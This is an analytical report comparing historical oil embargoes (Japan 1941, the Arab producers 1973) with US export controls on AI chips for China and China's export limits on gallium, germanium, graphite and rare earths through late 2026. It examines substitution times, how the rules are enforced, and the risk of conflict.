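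Japan then had to ship the oil home, and it had few tankers. Time magazine put the whole Japanese tanker fleet at 430,000 tons early in 1942, when one American company, Standard Oil of New Jersey, controlled about 2.2 million. The Planning Board expected Japan to lose 800,000 to a million tons of shipping of all kinds each year and thought it could replace the losses. By the end of the second year of the war, however, Japan was losing ships faster than it could build them. American submarines hunted tankers unsystematically at first but later made them their top target. By the spring of 1945 almost no oil was arriving from the south, although Japanese troops still held the main fields.

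In terms of the earlier numerical example, Japan captured most of the input in working order but could use only what it could carry home. Its planners had studied the capture of the oil fields in detail but were too optimistic about shipping the oil.

### Did the embargo cause the war?

The best evidence that the embargo led to war is that people predicted it would. Roosevelt said before the embargo, and again two days after ordering the freeze, that cutting off the oil would lead Japan to move into the Dutch East Indies. Time magazine also concluded that Japan would soon have to fight unless it gave up war altogether, though the magazine wrongly thought Japan's oil reserves were small. These judgments carry more weight than later explanations because they were made before anyone knew the outcome.

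Military planning supports the same conclusion. In March 1941 the Japanese navy had only a very rough study of a total war against the United States and Britain. The army and navy did not agree on a joint strategy for attacking those two countries and the Dutch until mid-August, after the freeze. Former Japanese officers had an interest in portraying their country as forced into war, but Morton, writing for the American side, also dates the first such plan to August.

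The historian Robert Butow argues in Prologue Magazine that Japan's leaders were heading for war of their own accord, and that Roosevelt did not drive them to it but could not find a way to stop them. Good evidence supports this view too. By January 1941 Japanese troops were training for the tropics, pilots were photographing Malaya and the Philippines, and Admiral Yamamoto had begun work on an attack on Pearl Harbor. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders decided to press south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

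The dispute over China was also an obstacle to any deal. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw its troops, and Tojo brought down Konoye's cabinet rather than agree. In November Japan offered to leave most of China after a peace treaty but to keep troops in some areas for about 25 years. It also proposed a smaller deal in which it would leave southern Indochina and the United States would supply oil and stop obstructing a settlement in China. American commanders wanted a temporary agreement to gain time, and officials drafted one. China protested sharply, Churchill supported the protest, and the Americans dropped the draft. Their reply of 26 November demanded full withdrawal from China and Indochina. When a senior Japanese adviser asked on 1 December whether "China" included Manchuria, the foreign minister said he wasn't sure but believed so.

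Distrust was also an obstacle, because Japan would still have depended on American oil after withdrawing, and its leaders could expect the Americans to use the same threat to demand more. Record thinks they found that dependence intolerable in itself. They knew their chances in a long war were poor, so they must have thought peace on American terms was even worse, since to them it meant giving up the empire as well as going short of fuel.

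The embargo probably explains the timing of the war better than its underlying cause. Without it, Japan could have waited to see whether Germany defeated the Soviet Union, and Konoye would have had more time to negotiate. But the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, and Japan could have ended it by giving up its conquests, an alternative to war that a government with smaller ambitions would have found tolerable.

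### The Arab oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States because it was arming Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. They also cut production, and the world price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. American officials considered seizing oil fields in the Persian Gulf. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, told the British ambassador that it was no longer obvious to him that the United States could not use force. It did not, and the producers lifted the embargo in March 1974.

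| Question | Japan, 1941 | United States, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the buyer seize the input in working order? | Largely, but it could not protect the tankers | Possibly, but with a risk of sabotage, a long occupation and a clash with the Soviet Union |
| Did it expect supply to continue? | It thought a break no more than an even chance before the freeze, and saw little hope afterward | It had reason to expect that diplomacy would restore supply |
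| How long was the substitution time? | Longer than its stocks would last | Months, since other producers could replace some of the lost oil |
| Could it retaliate? | Hardly, except by force | Yes, through arms, trade and its influence over Israel |

The United States still produced most of the oil it used, and oil companies could redirect cargoes from other countries to American ports. The 1973 embargo raised prices and caused lines at gas stations, but it did not threaten to immobilize the navy. The producers' demands were also easier to negotiate over, because American diplomats could work toward the Israeli withdrawal from occupied land that they wanted without giving up any American territory or power. Kissinger had reserved force for "strangulation," a level of shortage that the United States never came near but that Japan's leaders in 1941 expected to reach within two years.

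## American limits on China's access to AI chips

American limits on AI chips for China, like the oil embargo on Japan, have tightened in steps as officials closed loopholes in earlier rules. But chips last longer than oil. Japan burned its oil stocks and could calculate how many months they would last, while a company that owns AI chips can run them for years and falls behind only as its rivals buy newer ones. The United States has also never stopped the trade completely. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to Chinese companies, and in November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad.

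### How the rules measure a chip

The US government has tightened controls on semiconductor exports to China since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. AI chips became a main target in 2022. That year the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, sent letters blocking AI chip sales to China by Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers. On October 7 it then issued general rules on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, which it revised a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

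The rules sort chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

The 2022 rules covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, so that companies could not escape the controls by combining many small, powerful chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of only about 2,400.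 The H20 still had plenty of fast memory and sold very well in China, according to the Tom's Hardware article *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The United States banned its export to China in spring 2025 and lifted the ban in July.

A separate set of rules limits China's ability to make its own chips. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines there, and the United States has restricted many other kinds of chipmaking equipment. When BIS extended the American limits in December 2024, it also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, a list of foreign buyers that American suppliers need a license to serve. The stated purpose, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons,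 AI and other computing with military uses.

The United States claims authority over foreign companies such as TSMC because they use American machinery and software. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC part in an AI processor sold by Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that leads China's effort to replace Nvidia. The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC to stop supplying customers in mainland China with AI chips made with advanced processes, meaning those of 7 nanometers or smaller, according to Silicon's *US Orders TSMC To Halt AI Chip Sales To China*. A January 2025 rule also required fabs to investigate the designs and customers behind their orders.

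### The H200 licenses

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, under a plan that gave the US government a 25 percent cut. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. BIS would now judge license applications case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them, if the chip's TPP was below 21,000. That limit admits the H200 and AMD's MI325X but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

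Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). An independent tester in the United States must also check the chips. Because the chips pass through the country, the government can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register, a company may ship at most one chip of a given model to China and Macau for every two it ships to customers in the United States.

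The administration defended the sales by arguing that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). In a letter described in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*, two senior Democrats objected that the Justice Department had recently called chips of this kind "integral to modern military applications." Members of both parties backed bills to give Congress more control over the exports.

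The House Foreign Affairs Committee said on November 19, 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, which together make up 31 percent of the approved chips. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing, though being on the list does not prove that a company would use the chips for military work.

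China received far fewer chips than these figures suggest. By May about ten companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China, while AMD said only that it complies with the law. The approvals are therefore better evidence of what Washington was willing to allow than of how much computing power China gained. The gap between approvals and shipments could reflect the American conditions, Chinese reluctance to depend on a supplier that might stop selling again, or both.

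### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. As the United States tightened its controls on sales, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of top AI chip importers. Companies there built data centers and sold the computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

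The practice was probably legal, or at least widely believed to be. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new policy as a significant change from that advice. BIS now maintains that large arrangements of this kind have been illegal since 2023, when it began requiring a license for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It has urged companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

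ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter article that supports the controls, estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's total AI compute. They supply a third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The chips approved for sale by May would have provided only about three quarters of that amount, even if all of them had arrived.

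### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released a rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that never came into use.

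A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, in any country, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, each with a TPP of 15,800. Some press reports put it at 330 chips because they were counting Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, each with a TPP of about 36,000.

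| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number that reaches 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 330 |

This is a low limit for companies that train large models. The rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1,600 times as large.

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a data center in Malaysia. These total 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a license before it ships them. Splitting the chips between two buildings does not avoid the requirement if the operator links the sites to work as one, because the rule counts them together. Renting through a subsidiary in Singapore does not avoid it either, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is still Chinese. Even a customer with no Chinese owner can trigger the requirement if it is training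 models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The supplier has to find out who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the operator refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. If an operator starts renting chips already in place to a Chinese company above the limit, this counts as a new transfer that requires authorization. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

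An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media, once the supplier has filed the details. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

The rule separately requires licenses for any advanced AI chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on illegally. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Most shipments there need a license, but BIS presumes it will approve them, and some recipients need none, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, The Vanguard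 USA (2026) reported.

The rule's effect will depend heavily on how officials apply it. BIS will judge applications for remote access case by case, and it hasn't said what factors it will consider. In 1941, similar discretion let American officials turn a freeze that Roosevelt meant to be adjustable into a complete embargo. Officials could instead apply this rule leniently. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it firmly, since the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting and the president remains close to Nvidia's leadership. As first published, the rule also doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

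### Stricter terms for fabs

Chinese companies can also design their own AI chips and pay a foreign fab to make them. A fab may not know what a chip is for, so BIS tells it to assume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, is a controlled AI chip. Previously, a fab could overcome this presumption by checking technical details, such as whether the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory.

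The November rule closes that route to designers based in China and many other countries unless BIS has approved or authorized them. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek but no mainland Chinese company.

TSMC responded by suspending affected orders for chips at 16 nanometers and below until the customers obtain American licenses, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Chinese designers can generally still order chips on its much older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, provided they use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. Samsung reportedly paused some shipments as well. Some consumer-electronics customers also received notices of the suspensions, and the chips at risk may include those for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones, People News' *美禁令生效！傳停供中國16奈米晶片 台積電回應了* reported. TSMC also held some shipments for designers outside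 China while it checked whether they complied, according to *США закручивают гайки* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry had already objected on November 17. It accused the United States of departing from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, and called for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, on the day the rule took effect, so the threat may have been partly a bargaining move.

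### How long China would need to replace American chips

China already makes AI chips, so how long it would take to replace restricted ones depends on how good the replacements have to be and how many it needs. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was expected to produce only about 200,000 Ascend 910B processors for Huawei in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors that year. The SMIC estimate assumed that the company's output had not grown since 2024, so it may well be too low.

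The evidence from 2026 is less direct, but it shows that Chinese companies still depended heavily on foreign chips. Some Chinese designers of AI processors were using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until the new rule took effect, which suggests that SMIC could not make enough chips, or good enough ones, for them. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Blackwell chips. The developers could have obtained these chips only by renting or smuggling them. The applications to ship 3.4 million American chips also suggest dependence on foreign chips, although applying takes little effort and some buyers may have wanted only a reserve.

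In September 2025 Huawei announced a series of processors ending with the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. The 970's planned speed of 4,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers would give it a TPP of 32,000, a little below that of the B200, which Nvidia began shipping around the end of 2024. Even if Huawei keeps to its schedule, it will be about four years behind Nvidia on this measure. It can partly compensate by connecting more chips in each system, though this uses more electricity.

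Lithography is probably the slowest part to replace. SMIC makes its 7-nanometer chips with older machines that have to print some layers in several passes, which raises costs and the share of defective chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from a prototype to commercial production, though a team that can study finished machines and hire experienced engineers should be faster.

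These dates suggest that China will not match leading-edge production in volume before the early 2030s. This estimate is rough and relies on plans and reports from 2025 that may already be out of date. China could replace much of the foreign computing power sooner with larger numbers of weaker chips, especially for running models rather than training them.

### Delay, dependence and the risk of conflict

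Supporters of the controls argue that delay is valuable in itself. ChinaTalk estimates that the remote-access rule, if the government enforces it, would add six months to the American lead in AI. Those months could be important if AI systems soon begin to speed up AI research. Supporters also want to keep the chips from China's armed forces. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its Chip Security Act (2026), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said that advanced AI chips already drive events on the battlefields of Iran and Ukraine.

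The military argument for the controls is weaker for uses that need few chips. An army that wants to run AI on drones or analyze satellite images may need only a few thousand, and China can make or smuggle that many. The controls do more to limit the training of large models, which takes far more chips. Civilian companies do most of that training, so BIS's case for the controls is strongest if the most capable civilian models will also be the most useful in war.

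Critics reply that the delay is temporary and the lost business may not come back. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can slow China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He proposes combining narrower restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. When export controls block those purchases, Huawei gains customers, revenue and engineers who learn to work around the flaws in its products.

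The evidence is mixed on whether the controls slow or speed up China's switch to its own chips. They have surely increased demand for Chinese chips, but SMIC cannot get better lithography machines through demand alone. For at least the next few years, limits on equipment probably slow the switch more than extra customers speed it up. After that, the critics may prove right, since American controls would no longer work on a China with its own complete supply chain.

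In 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House panel on China, proposed a compromise that would let China buy chips only slightly better than those it could make in volume. The sales would take business from Huawei without giving Chinese developers much they could not build themselves. The policy of 2026 is rather different, as Al Bayan's *الكونغرس يكشف تناقضات سياسة تصدير التكنولوجيا إلى بكين* (2026) observes. The government approved the sale of finished American chips far better than the H20, and later made it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs manufactured abroad. These steps may protect Nvidia's position, but they give Beijing little reason to trust the supply.

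A cut-off also reduces what China would lose if war stopped the chip trade. That weakens its reasons not to attack plants that supply a rival, as in the earlier numerical example. China still has a large stake in trade with Taiwan because it buys older chips and many other goods there, but the restrictions on TSMC have removed the part most relevant to AI.

### The four questions applied to China

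China can seize very little AI computing capacity in working order. Smugglers can bring in finished chips, but having the chips doesn't help China build the machines that made them. The data centers that Chinese companies rent are in other countries. Fabs captured in Taiwan would be hard to keep running because they rely on foreign equipment, software and materials.

It is harder to tell what supply China's leaders expect. Since 2025 Washington has banned the H20, allowed it again, approved the H200 and restricted rented chips, all within about 20 months. China would be unwise to count on American chips after that, but it has reason to think a new deal might restore them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, considers a middle path between bargaining with China and strict enforcement the most likely American policy. Beijing's public response fits this mixed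 outlook, since it threatened countermeasures and asked for talks in the same statement. Japan's leaders had much less reason to hope for a deal in the autumn of 1941.

Even a substitution time of five or six years doesn't give China a good reason to fight for chips. In the earlier example, a state that had lost its whole supply did better to wait for a substitute than to fight, unless the wait exceeded about seven or eight years. China is better off than that state because it keeps the chips it has and makes more each year. The main danger is that its leaders come to believe the next few years will decide who controls AI. The American argument that every month of lead counts would strengthen that belief, and a substitute that arrives in 2032 would then seem too late to them.

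China can also retaliate without using force, which Japan could hardly do. In November 2025 the United States suspended, for one year, a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies owned by those on the Entity List (BIS 2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China postponed new limits on rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers could not quickly obtain elsewhere.

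## Chinese limits on gallium, germanium, graphite and rare earths

The rare earths that helped China win that suspension are among the minerals it refines more of than any other country. Between 2023 and 2025 China restricted exports of several of them, often soon after the United States set new limits on chips or raised tariffs. The trade is small. American companies imported about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, a tenth of the price of one extreme ultraviolet machine. But a shortage can stop production worth far more, because manufacturers have few ways to do without these minerals.

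### What each material does

Most chips are made of silicon, but gallium compounds work better at high frequencies and high power. *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026), lists defense electronics, high-performance computers and telecommunications among their uses. The compounds have no effective substitute in many military applications.

Germanium goes into the glass of fiber-optic data cables, lenses for infrared cameras and solar cells for satellites. Graphite forms the anode of a lithium-ion battery, the electrode that holds the lithium when the battery is charged. These batteries power electric cars, military equipment and some systems in data centers.

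Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Neodymium and praseodymium make very strong permanent magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps those magnets working at high temperatures. The magnets go into car motors, wind turbines, and the guidance, radar and flight-control systems of weapons. Yttrium protects turbine blades in jet engines and gas-fired power plants from heat, and scandium is used in chips for 5G phones.

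| Material | China's share of world output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99 percent of primary (newly extracted) metal, 2025 | Schnebele |
| Germanium | Largest producer, but no reliable figure exists | Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium* |
| Natural graphite | About 80 percent of mining, 2025 | Stewart (2026), in *Graphite (Natural)* |
| Magnet rare earths | 60 percent of mining, 91 percent of refining and 94 percent of finished magnets, 2024 | IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) |

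### Why refining is the chokepoint

China's share of rare earths rises at each step from the mine to the magnet, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures. The ore is fairly common. The United States mined 51,000 tons of rare earths in 2025, about 13 percent of the world total, but relied on imports for 67 percent of the compounds and metals it used, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026).

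Rare earths are difficult to separate because they are chemically so similar, and their ores often contain radioactive thorium and uranium, which few countries are equipped to handle. The only American separation plant attached to a large mine, at Mountain Pass in California, has mainly separated the lighter, more plentiful rare earths. In an interview for *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (Keen and Georges, 2026), an industry executive called processing, refining and qualification "the real pinch point". Qualification means the tests a customer runs before trusting a new supplier's material.

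Gallium and germanium pose a different problem because they are by-products. A ton of bauxite, or aluminum ore, contains about 50 grams of gallium on average, and most germanium comes from zinc ores and coal. Even a very high gallium price doesn't justify building a new plant to process bauxite, because gallium would bring in only a small part of the plant's revenue. Companies can add recovery equipment to plants they already run, but this works only while those plants stay in business. IEA (2026) reports that the fees zinc smelters charge for processing ore have recently turned negative, so smelters depend on selling by-products to survive.

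The hard step in making battery graphite is turning mined flakes into purified, rounded particles. China has only about a third of the world's known graphite reserves, by USGS figures. Outside China, only a handful of companies sell the main equipment for making battery-grade graphite, and just one or two sell the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity. Refineries also cost from 20 percent to more than 150 percent more to build outside the dominant country, and about 50 percent more to run. Besides ore, foreign competitors therefore need machines and skilled staff, and China has restricted exports of those too. It banned the export of rare-earth refining technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

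### From licenses to bans

In August 2023 China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium. Every shipment of gallium needed a committed end user, which made it hard for traders abroad to rebuild their stocks.

On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States extended its limits on chipmaking equipment, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) banned all sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. Anyone in any country who passed these Chinese materials on to an American buyer would be legally liable.

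On April 4, 2025, after President Trump's new tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium, yttrium and scandium, and magnets containing them. The controls applied to exports to every country. On October 9 China added five more rare earths, refining equipment, and materials for battery anodes. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value. The law firm Pillsbury (2025) describes this as China's first use of a rule modeled on American rules that apply to foreign factories.

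Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October measures for a year, paused the ban on mineral sales to the United States, and promised to buy soybeans. The United States suspended the Entity List rule on subsidiaries, halved one tariff, and dropped its threat of a further 100 percent tariff.

*China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (Lowenkron, 2025) reported that, according to the White House, China would issue general licenses under the deal that amounted to removing the April 2025 controls. China's announcements after the summit left those controls in place. Asia Financial's *China Says It'll Approve Rare Earth Licences For 'Civilian Use'* reported that Beijing confirmed in December 2025 that it had begun issuing general licenses. These were year-long permits for sales to individual customers, and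 only large Chinese producers could get them.

| Chinese measure | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licensing of gallium and germanium (August 2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use sales to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, with stricter graphite checks (December 2024) | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
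| Licensing of seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider controls on rare earths, battery materials and foreign-made goods (October 2025) | On hold until January 10, 2027 |

The measures still in force give China most of what it needs to restrict supply. A licensing office can hold back shipments without announcing it and can treat countries differently. In January 2026, China restricted dual-use exports to Japan after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, according to *China's rare-earth product exports fall as tensions with Japan draw focus* (Zhou, 2026).

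### Prices, factories and detours

The April 2025 controls caused the most visible damage. China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell to 1,239 tons in May, 74 percent less than a year earlier. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere ran short of magnets, and some cut production or temporarily closed factories. By December exports had recovered to 5,952 tons.

That recovery hid continuing shortages of some heavy rare earths. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that China sent 333 tons of yttrium to the United States in the eight months before the controls and only 17 tons in the eight months after. Aerospace companies began rationing yttrium. Suppliers to American chipmakers were also short of scandium early in 2026, and some turned away new customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmakers still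 suffering from rare earth shortages, says report* (2026).

By November 2026 yttrium cost about $1.15 million a ton in Europe, about 125 times the Chinese price of $9,144, according to Kern (2026), in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*. Japan received 4,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide from China that September, down from 51,000 a year earlier. The price gap was much smaller for other materials. In the IEA's July 2026 report, European prices were about five times Chinese prices for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, and almost three times for germanium.

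Price gaps like these encourage companies to route shipments through other countries. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that some companies did so during China's ban on exports to the United States. Trade figures suggest that this worked for gallium. American imports of gallium metal rose from 11,000 kilograms in 2024 to about 25,000 in 2025, although the ban was in effect for ten months of that year. Producers outside China made only about 9,000 kilograms of new metal. Some of the rest could have come from stocks and recycled scrap, but much of it probably came from China. Importers paid about 30 percent more per kilogram.

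Trade through third countries helped less with germanium. American imports of the metal fell by 67 percent in 2025, and even with larger purchases of germanium dioxide, total germanium imports fell by about a quarter. China had cut its worldwide exports of germanium metal from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025, so foreign traders had little to resell. The European price of the metal rose from $3,150 to $5,380 a kilogram between January and October 2025. The truce didn't quickly restore the trade. In December 2025, a month after China lifted the ban, its exports of wrought germanium were still 69 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Germanium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026).

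Graphite shows the least damage from the limits. China exported slightly more natural graphite in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, and average US import prices fell.

The IEA estimates that the October 2025 controls, if China applied them fully, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. Actual losses would be smaller wherever companies had stocks or could change their designs. High prices alone would do little harm to most users. If rare earths tripled in price, a car would cost about 0.1 percent more. The danger comes from shortages in which buyers can't get enough material for a time at any price, and China loses very little income by causing them.

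### How long other countries would need

**Gallium** is probably the easiest of the four to replace, because the world needs little of it. American companies use about 19,000 kilograms a year. Countries other than China, Japan and Russia are thought to have idle plants that could make about 100,000 kilograms a year, though some closed a decade or more ago. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and in November 2025 the Pentagon gave $29.9 million toward a demonstration plant in Louisiana. Meeting essential American needs without Chinese gallium would probably take two to four years.

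**Germanium** could take about as long. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced $18.1 million for 5N Plus to expand its Utah refinery to 20 tons a year, according to Project Blue's *USA bolsters downstream germanium refining capabilities for military applications* (2026). That is close to the 21 tons of metal the United States imported in 2024. The refinery will still need raw germanium, and a Tennessee mine that used to supply some has been shut since November 2023. Manufacturers can switch to another kind of glass for some infrared lenses.

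Replacing Chinese **graphite** will take longer, at least for batteries, and broad replacement before 2030 looks unlikely. A planned mine in Alaska could produce 175,000 tons of concentrate a year, more than twice what American companies use, but it had only completed its feasibility study in 2025. Two companies already made battery-grade particles in the United States, and at least eight more were considering plants there. Buying from other countries doesn't always avoid Chinese supply. Indonesia provided 31 percent of American imports of battery anode material in 2025, but it had also greatly increased its purchases of purified graphite from China, probably for a Chinese company's new plant in Indonesia. Synthetic graphite is an alternative, though China dominates anode production as a whole.

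Other countries could replace Chinese **rare earths** sooner for some uses than for others. In May 2025, the Australian company Lynas became the first company outside China to produce commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide, in Malaysia. It doesn't expect to produce yttrium there until 2028. CSIS expects purchases from Lynas and the American company MP Materials to meet a considerable part of American defense needs by the end of the decade, but is unsure about civilian industry. New mines take about eight years on average to develop. The IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026) estimates that existing and announced projects would cover only half of the mining, a quarter of the refining and less than a fifth of the magnets that countries outside China will need in 2035.

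Governments could shorten these times by spending more. The IEA estimates that diversified supply chains for magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over ten years. By CSIS's count, the Trump administration has already committed more than $7.3 billion to rare earths. As part of that effort, it guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, compared with an average market price of $69 in 2025. Without such a guarantee, private investors would worry that Chinese producers could bankrupt a new plant by selling more cheaply.

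Stockpiles don't replace new refineries, but they would help sooner, and could keep essential factories running while companies build the refineries. The IEA estimates that countries other than the main supplier could hold emergency stocks of 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year.

Supply has diversified only modestly so far. China's share of rare-earth refining has slipped a little because of new American projects and more production in Malaysia. For the other minerals in the IEA's report, the top refining country's average share rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. CSIS argues that China's controls have backfired by uniting its customers. That may prove true, but output has grown much more slowly than announcements and loans.

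### The test of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, China extended its pause on the October 2025 export controls by two months. A week later the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to AI chips in foreign data centers, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. China could have retaliated by letting the pause on its ban on mineral exports to the United States expire on November 27. Instead, it extended that pause too on November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

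This is evidence of restraint, because China had to act to keep mineral exports going. It had several reasons to do so. The truce also covered tariffs, American officials could enforce the chip rule leniently, and the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. The extension came hours after Trump helped Jensen Huang, who opposes strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

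China also gave up very little. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organization, told VOA (2026) that the extension lasted only two months and left China's export-control system intact. Kern called the November 9 extension "a cheap gift" because the controls it covered had been frozen for a year, while the rules restricting yttrium stayed in force. American officials were already complaining about slow deliveries. A former senior official told The National that some in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered".

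American restraint is harder to find. In 2025 China's controls helped push Washington to back down in the trade war, most clearly by suspending the subsidiaries rule. But dependence on Chinese materials didn't prevent a major new American chip rule in November 2026. American officials may have thought that China wouldn't retaliate so close to a summit, or that the rule was worth the risk. On November 25 Washington then announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond.

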